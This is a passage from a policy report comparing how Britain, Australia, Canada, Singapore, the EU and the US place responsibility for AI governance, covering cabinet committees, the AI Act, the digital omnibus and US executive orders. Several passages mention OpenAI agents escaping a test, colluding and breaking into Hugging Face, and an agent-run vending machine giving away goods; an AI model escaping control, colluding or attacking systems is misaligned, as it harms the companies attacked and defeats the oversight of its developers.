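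### Attention, money and authority

The biggest change was in how much attention AI received. In July, Burnham's main priorities were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. By the end of November, he was questioning the heads of AI companies himself and had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He called the issue's rise in prominence since July "unbelievable".

The July reorganisation may have made it easier for the institute's warning to reach him, but it probably did not cause most of this change. The Hugging Face break-in, warnings from AI researchers and the attack on the pensions department would have concerned any prime minister. Sunak had met the same companies and held an international summit while AI was in DSIT.

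The new £500 million is modest beside what the government already spends on AI. It comes on top of £200 million from the last spending review. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that, before the break-up, ministers had already announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, more than one and a half times the combined £700 million. The Treasury could also have given the new money to DSIT. The announcement gave a single figure for testing, cyber defence and public services, without specifying the institute's share.

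Legal authority over AI developers has hardly changed. The institute's move to the prime minister's office gave it more prestige but no power to demand a model. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute had had privileged access to the Mythos models earlier in the year.

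In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in. Narayan said in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute's hundred experts lack the legal right of entry that the first four factory inspectors had, so they need a company's cooperation.

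On 30 November Burnham again asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will create firmer duties, including a requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but these will apply to essential services, data centres and IT providers. Ministers promised only to review whether the rules should apply to government services like the one just attacked. Britain is asking the G20 to support incident reporting and independent checks, though it has not yet made them compulsory for frontier developers at home.

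### Whether the cabinet committee repairs the split

The committee can solve one problem created by the July split, that no one below the prime minister can settle disputes among the three departments, because a cabinet committee's decisions by convention bind the whole government. For example, some data centre projects face waits of fifteen years for a grid connection, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. A committee under the prime minister can order the energy department to change its priorities, which an AI minister cannot do.

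The committee is much less suited to daily work. Officials who once shared a department still have to find one another, and the culture department still has to persuade others to follow its digital standards. A committee of busy ministers cannot decide each of these questions. It could assign every part of AI policy to a named minister and publish the list, which would meet Dunlop's demand for clearer responsibilities. The announcement of 30 November named only Burnham as a member and did not redistribute any functions.

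The committee does not make AI policy easier for parliament to scrutinise either. Cabinet committees meet in private, and MPs have already had trouble reaching the security institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that a request made in July was not confirmed until September, when the institute offered a date on which parliament was not sitting. Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, saw merit in embedding technology across government but asked which ministers would be responsible for what.

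Burnham needed no new law to create the committee, so a successor could abolish it as quickly as Burnham abolished DSIT.

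## Where Australia, Canada and Singapore placed responsibility for AI

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up an Office of AI in his own department in July 2026, the same month Britain moved its AI strategy to the centre of government. Canada had appointed a minister for AI a year earlier without creating a department of AI. Singapore's prime minister chairs a National AI Council, but existing ministries and regulators still carry out policy in the industries they oversee. None of the three countries has a company that trains the most capable models, so their governments are dealing with technology that foreign firms build.

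### Australia's issue-by-issue approach

Australian ministers accepted that AI was a cross-cutting issue before they changed who was in charge of it. Their April response, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), states that AI "cuts across all sectors and Government portfolios". The industry department coordinated the response and consulted the prime minister's, defence and foreign affairs departments, among others.

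Australian ministers also relied mainly on existing law. Their National AI Plan of December 2025 set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. A jobseeker unfairly rejected by a hiring program would turn to discrimination law, and a musician whose songs were in a training dataset would turn to copyright law. Each body of law has its own minister and its own courts or regulators, and none was designed specifically for AI developers.

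In *AI in Australia's interests*, the speech announcing the new office, Albanese called this approach "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He thought it had been natural because AI touches on every minister's work, but argued that the government now had to coordinate. AI's breadth was therefore a reason for both the old arrangement and the new one, so something else must have prompted the change.

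*We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) describes state governments competing for investment, technology companies complaining that policy was incoherent, and a governing Labor Party divided over regulation. Some members wanted to attract frontier AI companies with light regulation and legal exemptions, while others wanted tight restrictions on the technology. Albanese took control of the debate just before the party's national conference. A dispute like this is a fair reason for a prime minister to step in, but it could be resolved long before the office closes.

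The government had meanwhile spread responsibility for its own use of AI across departments. According to Middleton, it first tried to ban public servants from using personal AI accounts for work, then gave up because too many already did. Every department now has a chief AI officer and several "AI champions" who promote its use. This is mainstreaming, but it aims to get officials to use AI rather than to prepare the country for its effects.

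### What the Office of AI can do

The office coordinates the design of new Australian Standards for AI, which the government hopes to bring to parliament in early 2027. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton), the media release that accompanied the speech, says the standards will cover large data centres and the use of Australian creative work in training AI. Data centre operators will have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections and use water efficiently. AI companies will need an artist's consent before training models on the artist's work.

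The rules for data centres are the best argument for putting the office where it is. Albanese wants new centres to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. A centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that produces a quarter of its maximum output on average would need a capacity of 400 megawatts to match that. The centre would still need other power every night, so the operator would also have to pay for batteries or some other backup. A project like this involves the federal energy minister, a state planning authority and a water supplier. An industry minister has no forum comparable to National Cabinet, which Albanese chairs and where he planned to seek the state premiers' agreement in August.

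Copyright is a second case in which one ministry's solution creates a problem for another. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page says the office is to help "unlock AI training in Australia" while providing strong protection for creators. These aims conflict whenever a developer wants to train a model on Australian books without paying what their authors ask. *澳大利亚政府成立AI办公室* (白, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, mentions earlier reports that Anthropic had offered to train its Claude models in Australia but was unwilling to negotiate and pay copyright fees under existing law. The prime minister can decide on such an offer, which the Attorney-General and the industry minister could otherwise argue over for months.

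The office has no legal powers because Albanese created it by announcement, not by statute. Other ministers kept their responsibilities. The Treasurer handles AI's role in productivity, the employment minister handles its effects at work, the communications minister handles the online duty of care, and the defence and home affairs ministers handle security. In July the office was also to work closely with Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy. If Ayres and the energy minister disagree, the office can prepare a compromise, but only Albanese or the cabinet can impose it.

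The government launched the office without stating its budget or staff numbers. 白 reports that Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, thought Australia had an enormous opportunity to raise wages and living standards by becoming more competitive, and that creating more jobs in the prime minister's own office was no answer. This criticism is a little unfair, since the planned rules would do more than create jobs for officials. But there is a risk that if the bill stalls, the office will have taken up senior officials' time without changing what anyone outside government has to do.

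Transformative AI is largely missing from the office's work. Middleton quotes Charlton calling AI "in some ways, incredibly dangerous", and Albanese cited a defence strategy's assessment that AI and machine learning have the greatest potential for technological disruption. Yet the planned standards mostly cover land, electricity, water and copyright. A later announcement was to cover consumer safety, building on the recently established AI Safety Institute. Australia has therefore given AI a place at the centre of government without treating it as a civilisational priority. Data centres need approval from many authorities, which is a reason to coordinate centrally whether or not AI models ever outperform human scientists.

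Albanese's own historical precedents also suggest that central control would not be permanent. He compared the Office of AI with the coordinated approaches Australia developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. Both fields now have specialist regulators outside the prime minister's department, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the Gene Technology Regulator. If AI followed the same path, the office would write the first rules and then hand over to a specialist regulator.

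Parliament has since suggested something similar. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that a joint committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations in November and that its plan includes a new safety regulator. Such a regulator could have the enforcement powers the Office of AI lacks.

The committee's work had already caused an argument about the prime minister's influence. In October it sent Albanese an open letter with early advice on copyright, infrastructure and data security. David Pocock, an independent senator, objected that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up the recommendations beforehand, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The news agency AAP saw the notes, which included several suggested changes and the word "fine" beside some passages. The committee's Labor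 chair and Liberal co-chair both insisted it was working independently.

This does not reflect directly on the Office of AI, because the adviser worked for Albanese's political office and the Office of AI is part of the civil service. But when a prime minister is personally responsible for a policy, criticism of the policy is also criticism of the prime minister, so advisers have more reason to read a committee's letter before it goes out.

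### A Canadian minister without a department

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, appointed Evan Solomon in May 2025 as the country's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Solomon had no AI department and relied on officials in the industry department, which had its own minister.

Such a minister has very little direct authority. Suppose Solomon believed the immigration department's software for sorting applications was making too many mistakes. The immigration minister answers for that software and pays for it, while the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, sets the binding rules on automated decisions by federal bodies. Solomon could raise the matter in cabinet, offer expert help or ask Carney to intervene, but could not order the department to switch the software off. He has even less authority over hospitals and schools,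 because the provinces run them.

Maxwell, who teaches technology entrepreneurship at York University in Toronto, complains in *AI is not a sector* that Carney gave Solomon no specific mandate. Carney sent all ministers a single mandate letter, which mentioned AI only vaguely. Maxwell sees AI as a capability that will change how every part of government works. Canada had strategies for using AI in the federal public service and for supporting research and start-ups, but in Maxwell's view neither addressed how to redesign health care or education around AI. Existing uses, including the immigration software and an internal chatbot, were isolated projects. Ownership was fragmented and mandates overlapped.

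Maxwell would like Carney to take charge of AI personally, as Ontario premier Dalton McGuinty did with research and innovation when he appointed himself minister for it in 2005. But Maxwell also argues that AI policy fails unless it starts from real uses in particular fields, such as diagnosis or curriculum design. A prime minister has neither the time nor the knowledge to design those uses, so Carney would have to set the direction and hold ministers to it while health and education officials do the designing. Maxwell's most practical suggestion is to make digital readiness part of federal transfers to the provinces, which would give the federal government some influence over hospitals it doesn't run. The finance minister would probably have more say over those transfers than an AI minister.

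Mark Robbins, a researcher and public servant in Ottawa, considered the obvious remedy of giving the minister a department in an article for Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, around 2020. He concluded that a department of AI would be no clear improvement, partly because the things people call AI have little in common technically. The rules for a traffic camera that uses AI, for example, have more to do with traffic cameras than with a program that plays chess. Robbins thinks a department of AI would lack a clear purpose, much as a "department of electricity" responsible for every electrical device would.

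General-purpose models have weakened this argument. The same model can now translate a letter, describe a photograph and write software, so a single defect can appear in all three uses. A translation service and a police camera still raise different legal questions, as Robbins argued, but both may now depend on the same supplier.

His warning about concentrating staff has held up better. In 2011 Canada created Shared Services Canada to centralise the federal government's IT services. Robbins reports that people blamed the change for making those services worse, and that within nine years the government judged the agency in need of "renewal". A department of AI could likewise take from other departments the people who understand both the technology and those departments' work. Creating it would also require what Robbins calls a "huge bureaucratic street fight" over powers that hundreds of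 bodies hold.

Robbins considers a milder option, in which departments keep their own AI projects and borrow experts from a central pool. He thinks an existing body such as Statistics Canada could provide the pool if it updated its own knowledge of AI. The pool would solve the shortage of specialists but would not give anyone the authority to settle disputes, which Maxwell thinks Ottawa lacks. Canada's AI minister can speak for AI in cabinet, but whether colleagues listen depends mainly on how strongly the prime minister supports the minister's requests.

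### Singapore's council and its missions

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced the National AI Council in his February 2026 Budget speech and said he would chair it. He also announced national AI missions for advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care.

The missions divide the work between the centre and the sectors. A council under the prime minister can choose a goal, such as shortening the wait for a medical scan, and press the ministries involved to meet it. The health ministry still decides how public hospitals should reorganise, and the medical device regulator still decides whether the software is safe. If privacy rules prevented hospitals from sharing the images the software needs, the two sides could take the dispute to the council instead of leaving it unresolved for years.

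Wong was also finance minister when he announced the council, so he could both set a mission and fund it. In Canada, an AI minister who wants money has to persuade a finance minister with other priorities. Singapore's arrangement depends heavily on Wong, however, and a later prime minister might give the finance ministry to somebody else.

Singapore's size also helps. It has no states or provinces, so its government can change the rules for data centres or hospitals without anything like Australia's National Cabinet. Canada would therefore gain much less from copying the council, because most Canadian patients and pupils would remain outside its reach.

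With only four missions, Singapore's prime minister doesn't have to follow AI in every ministry, whereas Policy Exchange's plan for Britain would put an AI minister in every department. But the missions are meant to spread AI through industries, and some dangers aren't specific to any industry. The health and finance missions would not help if a foreign developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Singaporean company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

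Missions can also give a regulator conflicting duties. The Monetary Authority of Singapore both supervises banks and promotes the country as a financial centre. A national goal of spreading AI through finance could make it harder for the authority to tell a bank to slow its adoption of AI. The council can settle such a conflict, but its chair has publicly committed himself to the mission's success.

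### What twenty governments can require of developers

Australia, Canada and Singapore all appear in the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues of how governments regulate general-purpose AI when no frontier developer has its headquarters on their territory. It covers nineteen countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, plus the European Union. Canada was a borderline case because the Canadian company Cohere trains general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues included it because published third-party estimates put the computation used to train those models below the frontier threshold.

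Five researchers searched official legal texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They looked for four kinds of rule:

- duties to assess risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or society;
- requirements to test models or verify claims about them;
- prohibitions, together with any means of detecting breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

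The dataset has a separate entry for each relevant section of a law, strategy or guidance document. It also has an entry wherever a complete search found no rule of a given kind, so readers can distinguish a confirmed absence from a question nobody had checked.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules of at least three kinds, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. No government outside the European Union had placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Australia had just put AI in its prime minister's department, Canada had a minister for AI and Singapore had an AI council under its prime minister, but none of the three had imposed this duty. Many governments had set up bodies that can evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies could act on what they found.

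The 22 per cent figure does not measure how much power governments have, because a long guidance document may contribute many provisions and a short statute only one. Schwab and colleagues also excluded most laws that do not specifically mention AI, so the survey understates what existing regulators can do about AI in their own fields. For example, it would not count a medicines regulator's general power to recall a dangerous device, even if the device ran on a general-purpose model. The survey also leaves out defence and national security, where many of the rules are secret.

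With those limits, it is good evidence about where binding duties fall. They mostly apply to organisations that buy or use AI, such as banks, hospitals and online platforms, because existing regulators already supervised those organisations. This saves governments a lot of time because they don't have to create a new authority or wait for a foreign company to cooperate. They can also punish a bank that uses a model badly even if the model's developer has no office in the country. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power ambitions whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks such governments should focus on how people use AI because they cannot constrain American developers.

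The drawback of this approach is that enforcement usually begins only after somebody misuses a system or suffers harm. Prohibitions in the survey targeted uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities. A government that bans the use of AI to plan a biological attack can prosecute the attacker, but it has no right to check beforehand whether a model would help. Developers largely determine that during training, and everyone who builds on the model inherits the result.

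Reporting through separate sectors can also hide a shared fault. Suppose organisations must tell their sector's regulator about any failure that harms at least 100 people, and a defect in one model harms 40 people in each of five sectors. The defect harms 200 people in total, but no organisation has to report it. Schwab and colleagues found that the jurisdictions they studied generally had no way of adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses.

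A central office could add up the incidents if hospitals and banks had to report their smaller ones to it. This would require a change in reporting law, which each of these governments could make itself, and Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Getting access to a foreign developer's models before release is much harder. A country of Singapore's size can threaten a developer with little more than the loss of a small market, so it would probably need to act with larger countries.

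## How the European Union combines one AI law with laws for each sector

The European Union's binding duty on developers to evaluate their models comes from the AI Act, a law that applies across sectors. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Britain's prime minister took charge of AI without such a law, whereas the EU passed its law more than two years before its national leaders first discussed AI in depth. The Act leaves a lot to the laws and regulators of individual sectors, and in 2026 EU lawmakers argued for months over how much.

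### Uses, products and models

The Act sorts most AI systems by what people are supposed to use them for. There are four classes:

- **Prohibited practices** include some kinds of social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 they have also included systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.
- **High-risk systems** are either regulated products (or their safety components) that need an outside assessment, or systems intended for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice.
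- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, which must disclose that they are machines, and generators of synthetic images.
- **All other systems**, such as spam filters, have almost no duties under the Act.

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The systems must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

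This scheme doesn't work well for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that lawmakers added separate rules for such models late in the negotiations. Every provider must document its model and inform the companies that build on it. The Act classes the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely, as having "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

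A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Providers that follow it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, contrary to what Gardhouse and colleagues write. Providers can still rely on an approved code to show that they comply.

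### The AI Office and the national authorities

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department and has no legal independence. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because it still seems to have some discretion in its daily work. National market surveillance authorities, which can take unsafe products off the market, supervise most AI systems.

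The July amendments expanded the AI Office's role by giving it sole supervision of AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The first power has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. For example, the AI Office now supervises both a developer's model and the chatbot the developer builds on it. If a bank builds a lending tool on that model, a national authority supervises the tool, while the AI Office still supervises the model.

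For the systems it supervises, the office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access. It can also fine companies that refuse up to 5 per cent of their average daily turnover for each day they do so. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable powers. But the office can enter only premises inside the EU. If a company keeps its staff and servers in California, the office has to inspect remotely and rely on the threat of fines.

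Divided supervision also takes time. When a national authority suspects a breach by a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to answer. That delay may be tolerable for a badly labelled chatbot, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took only days to do so.

### Two lists of products

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. If a product covered by these laws contains high-risk AI, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. Section B includes the laws on aircraft, cars and trains. The AI Act also classifies AI in these products as high-risk, but few of its other provisions apply. Instead, the Commission is supposed to add the requirements to each sector's own rules.

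How much protection remains depends on the instructions lawmakers give the Commission. When it writes certain aviation rules, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account", which leaves it considerable freedom. Lawmakers were stricter about machinery, which moved from section A to section B in July. The Commission must add rules that reflect the relevant requirements and offer consistent protection, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

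These instructions list the requirements for the AI itself and the manufacturer's duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reports. They omit the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee them. A factory owner may have similar duties under workplace safety law, but the move to section B does not guarantee that.

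### A lung-scan tool under two laws

Suppose a company wants to sell European hospitals an AI tool that helps diagnose disease from lung scans. Software meant for diagnosis is a medical device, and a device like this generally needs approval from a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a national government. Because the tool needs this outside assessment, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains.

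| | Device rules | AI Act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Clinical evidence, safety, quality management | Training data, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness | A notified body, in one assessment |
| Serious incident | Report harm to patients | Report breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination | National authorities |
| Use in hospital | Few duties for the hospital | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff, keep logs | National authorities |
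| Underlying general-purpose model | No direct duties for its developer | Documentation, plus evaluation if the model has systemic risk | The AI Office |

The two laws overlap most before a device is sold. Both require risk management, technical documents and a quality system, and the AI Act allows the manufacturer to combine the work for both. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need separate approval from an AI authority.

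The AI Act adds a duty for the company to examine its data for biases. Suppose the company tests the tool on scans from 60 men and 40 women with lung cancer, and the tool finds the cancer in 58 of the men and 32 of the women. It finds 90 per cent of the cancers overall, but 97 per cent of those in men and only 80 per cent of those in women. A careful assessor might notice this bias under the device rules as well, because clinical evidence has to fit the patients who will use the device. The extra duty is therefore most useful when the device assessor is less careful or knows little about how training data can lead to errors.

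The AI Act also partly closes the gap left when a manufacturer builds a medical tool on another company's model. Under the July amendments, the model's supplier and the manufacturer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the manufacturer needs to comply. If the tool starts missing tumours because of a fault in the model, the device authority will probably hear of it first, but the AI Office has the power over the model's developer, so each needs the other's information. If one company makes both the model and the device, a national authority still supervises the device, because the AI Office's exclusive authority over such systems does not cover regulated products.

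For now the company has to follow only the device rules, since the high-risk duties for products don't start until 2 August 2028. If it has lawfully sold a type and model before then, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares manufacturers from having old products reassessed, but it may also tempt some to postpone improvements.

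### The fight over the digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, called the digital omnibus on AI. Technical standards were late, and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were not yet in place, so the Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk duties. It also wanted to simplify other duties. Debate over the proposal soon widened to whether AI duties for products that already had their own law should be in the AI Act at all.

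The medical technology industry wanted devices moved to section B. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, gave the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker already has to prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so the association argued that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat the work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". It made the same argument about glucose monitors, where the AI's risk is inseparable from the device's.

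Duplication would be hardest on small firms. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, and about 90 per cent of them are small or medium-sized. But the AI Act provides for a single assessment, so the industry's complaint about a separate procedure is overstated. Its complaint about standards and paperwork is stronger, because a small manufacturer still has to work out how two sets of requirements fit together.

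Health campaigners opposed the move. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that come with it. It argued that copying AI requirements into the device laws would not close the gap. The weak wording on aviation partly supports this fear, although lawmakers could have written stricter instructions for devices, as they later did for machinery.

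The European Parliament sided with the industry, voting by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to section B, according to Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal expected in late April. Negotiators reached one on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

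The final law gave each side something:

- Medical devices stayed in section A, as the Council wanted.
- Machinery moved to section B. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German occupational safety body, this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act duties because a section A law already gives equal or better protection.
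- The duties for systems in the eight sensitive areas moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The question of which law should mainly govern AI in medical devices is already open again. In December 2025 the Commission had separately proposed a reform that would make the device laws the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final law.

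TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, criticised the committee's position, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the two changes could reinforce each other. A device is high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs outside assessment. If a reform let a manufacturer assess its own device, that device would also drop out of the high-risk class, even if it remained in section A.

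### Agents and unfinished standards

An AI agent, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, is hard to fit into a law organised by intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for drinks the staff wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The high-risk duties would probably not have applied, because selling snacks is not among the eight sensitive areas, but much the same agent could be instructed to sort job applications, which is covered.

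The Commission tried to deal with this in draft guidelines of May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This closes an easy loophole, but it could also bring a very large number of ordinary assistants into the high-risk class.

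Even when an agent is in the right class, the Act's tests may not suit it. An assessor can measure the accuracy of a scan-reading tool by counting missed cancers. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, which has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities and has no single correct allocation. A housing authority would know far more about those trade-offs than a general AI regulator, so applying the horizontal law here requires help from the sector.

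Sector laws would deal less well with dangers that originate in the model. If a model can reproduce sensitive training data, its developer can limit the problem once for everybody, whereas sector rules would make hundreds of companies each build a filter. A model that helps attackers break into computers, or that escapes its developer's control, may never be part of a regulated product. Under the code of practice, providers should test models with tools and over long tasks, and consider whether the models might collude with other AI systems. OpenAI's agents did something close to colluding before they attacked Hugging Face.

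But developers can't predict every danger either, because some appear only when another company connects the model to particular tools and data. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the companies along this chain need information from one another, and that the Act requires them to share only some of it.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues examine the more basic difficulty of turning a general legal phrase into a test. The Act requires the lung-scan tool to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A standard then has to specify how to measure missed cancers, and an engineer has to choose the scans and run the test. European standards bodies are supposed to write the standards for each sector, but the Commission has not yet adopted them.

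They argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable and even useful, because regulators and companies learn what a rule should mean by trying to apply it. Part of this learning is meant to happen in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Each member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027. The argument is persuasive for a new technology, but the EU has had to postpone the AI law's main duties, partly because the standards were missing. Regulators also learn less while those duties are suspended.

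### The leaders' first discussion

The AI Act covers almost every part of the economy, but that didn't make AI a priority for the heads of government. Lawmakers adopted it as an EU internal market law, on the same treaty basis as ordinary product rules, and its main enforcer is part of one Commission department. On 13 November 2026, 27 months after the Act entered into force, the leaders of the 27 member states met in Dublin for what Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes as their first in-depth discussion of AI.

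EU leaders had invited Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, to talk about Europe's position in the global industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI, was to join the discussion of safety, cybersecurity and jobs. António Costa, the president of the European Council, called for faster adoption, more investment and less dependence on foreign technology. He also stressed supervision and international cooperation. The war in Ukraine was also on the day's agenda.

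Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the EU was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing models, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, reported that this plan was stalling. Von der Leyen also estimated that Europe needed to invest at least €500 billion to reach its wider goal of technological sovereignty, and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting. Neither figure was a reserved share of the EU's budget, such as the one it has for climate.

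Funding for supervision is less secure. The July amendments oblige the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leave the amount to the normal budget process. Gardhouse and colleagues think that overseeing agents will require deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments already struggle to provide. The leaders could give the office its own budget line in the EU's next long-term budget, which they have to negotiate anyway. Costa plans to put AI on their agenda again in February 2027.

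## How the United States divides AI among its agencies and the White House

Most companies that build frontier models are American, but the United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Presidents have governed AI mainly through executive orders, which tell federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them. An order can assign agencies a great deal of work in a day, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. In December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals to create a more durable federal regulator for frontier AI.

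### The order of October 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 spread responsibility for AI across the federal government. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, the Congressional Research Service (2023) counted over 100 specific actions assigned to more than 50 federal bodies. The Commerce Department had far more than the average of about two. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear or biological weapons, while the Labor Department wrote principles for employers. A White House AI Council, chaired by a deputy chief of staff, coordinated the work.

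A year later, Biden's White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked 13 requirements on management and hiring and found that agencies had met all of them. This is a better record than most cross-cutting strategies achieve, but agencies could complete many of the actions by publishing a report, a plan or guidance.

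Binding rules took longer. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

### What outlived the repeal

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump signed an order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies' finished work therefore stayed in place unless someone removed it.

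The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Agencies also kept their chief AI officers, because Trump's budget office retained the post when it replaced Biden's instructions with its own. A pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing power continued too. The White House AI Council and the reporting duty for developers ended. In June 2026 Trump also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to LeoDex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence*.

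Most of what survived had staff or users, and the new administration could use it for its own aims. The council had neither staff nor users once the president who created it left office. Statutes were even more likely to survive. Trump's order of 23 January took its definition of AI from existing federal law, as the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows.

That order gave the president's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency 180 days to write an action plan with other White House offices and any agencies the first two considered relevant. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, contained more than 90 policy actions. Its aims differed sharply from Biden's, with much more emphasis on removing regulation and building data centres, but it divided up the work in much the same way. CAISI was to evaluate frontier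 models for national security risks, and the council of chief AI officers, also kept from the Biden years, became the main forum for coordinating agencies' own use of AI.

### The White House in late 2026

Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the White House's order of 2 June 2026 a notable departure for an administration that had resisted most proposals that might slow AI development. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would be a hindrance. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out how the government, which has no AI department, tries to examine frontier models.

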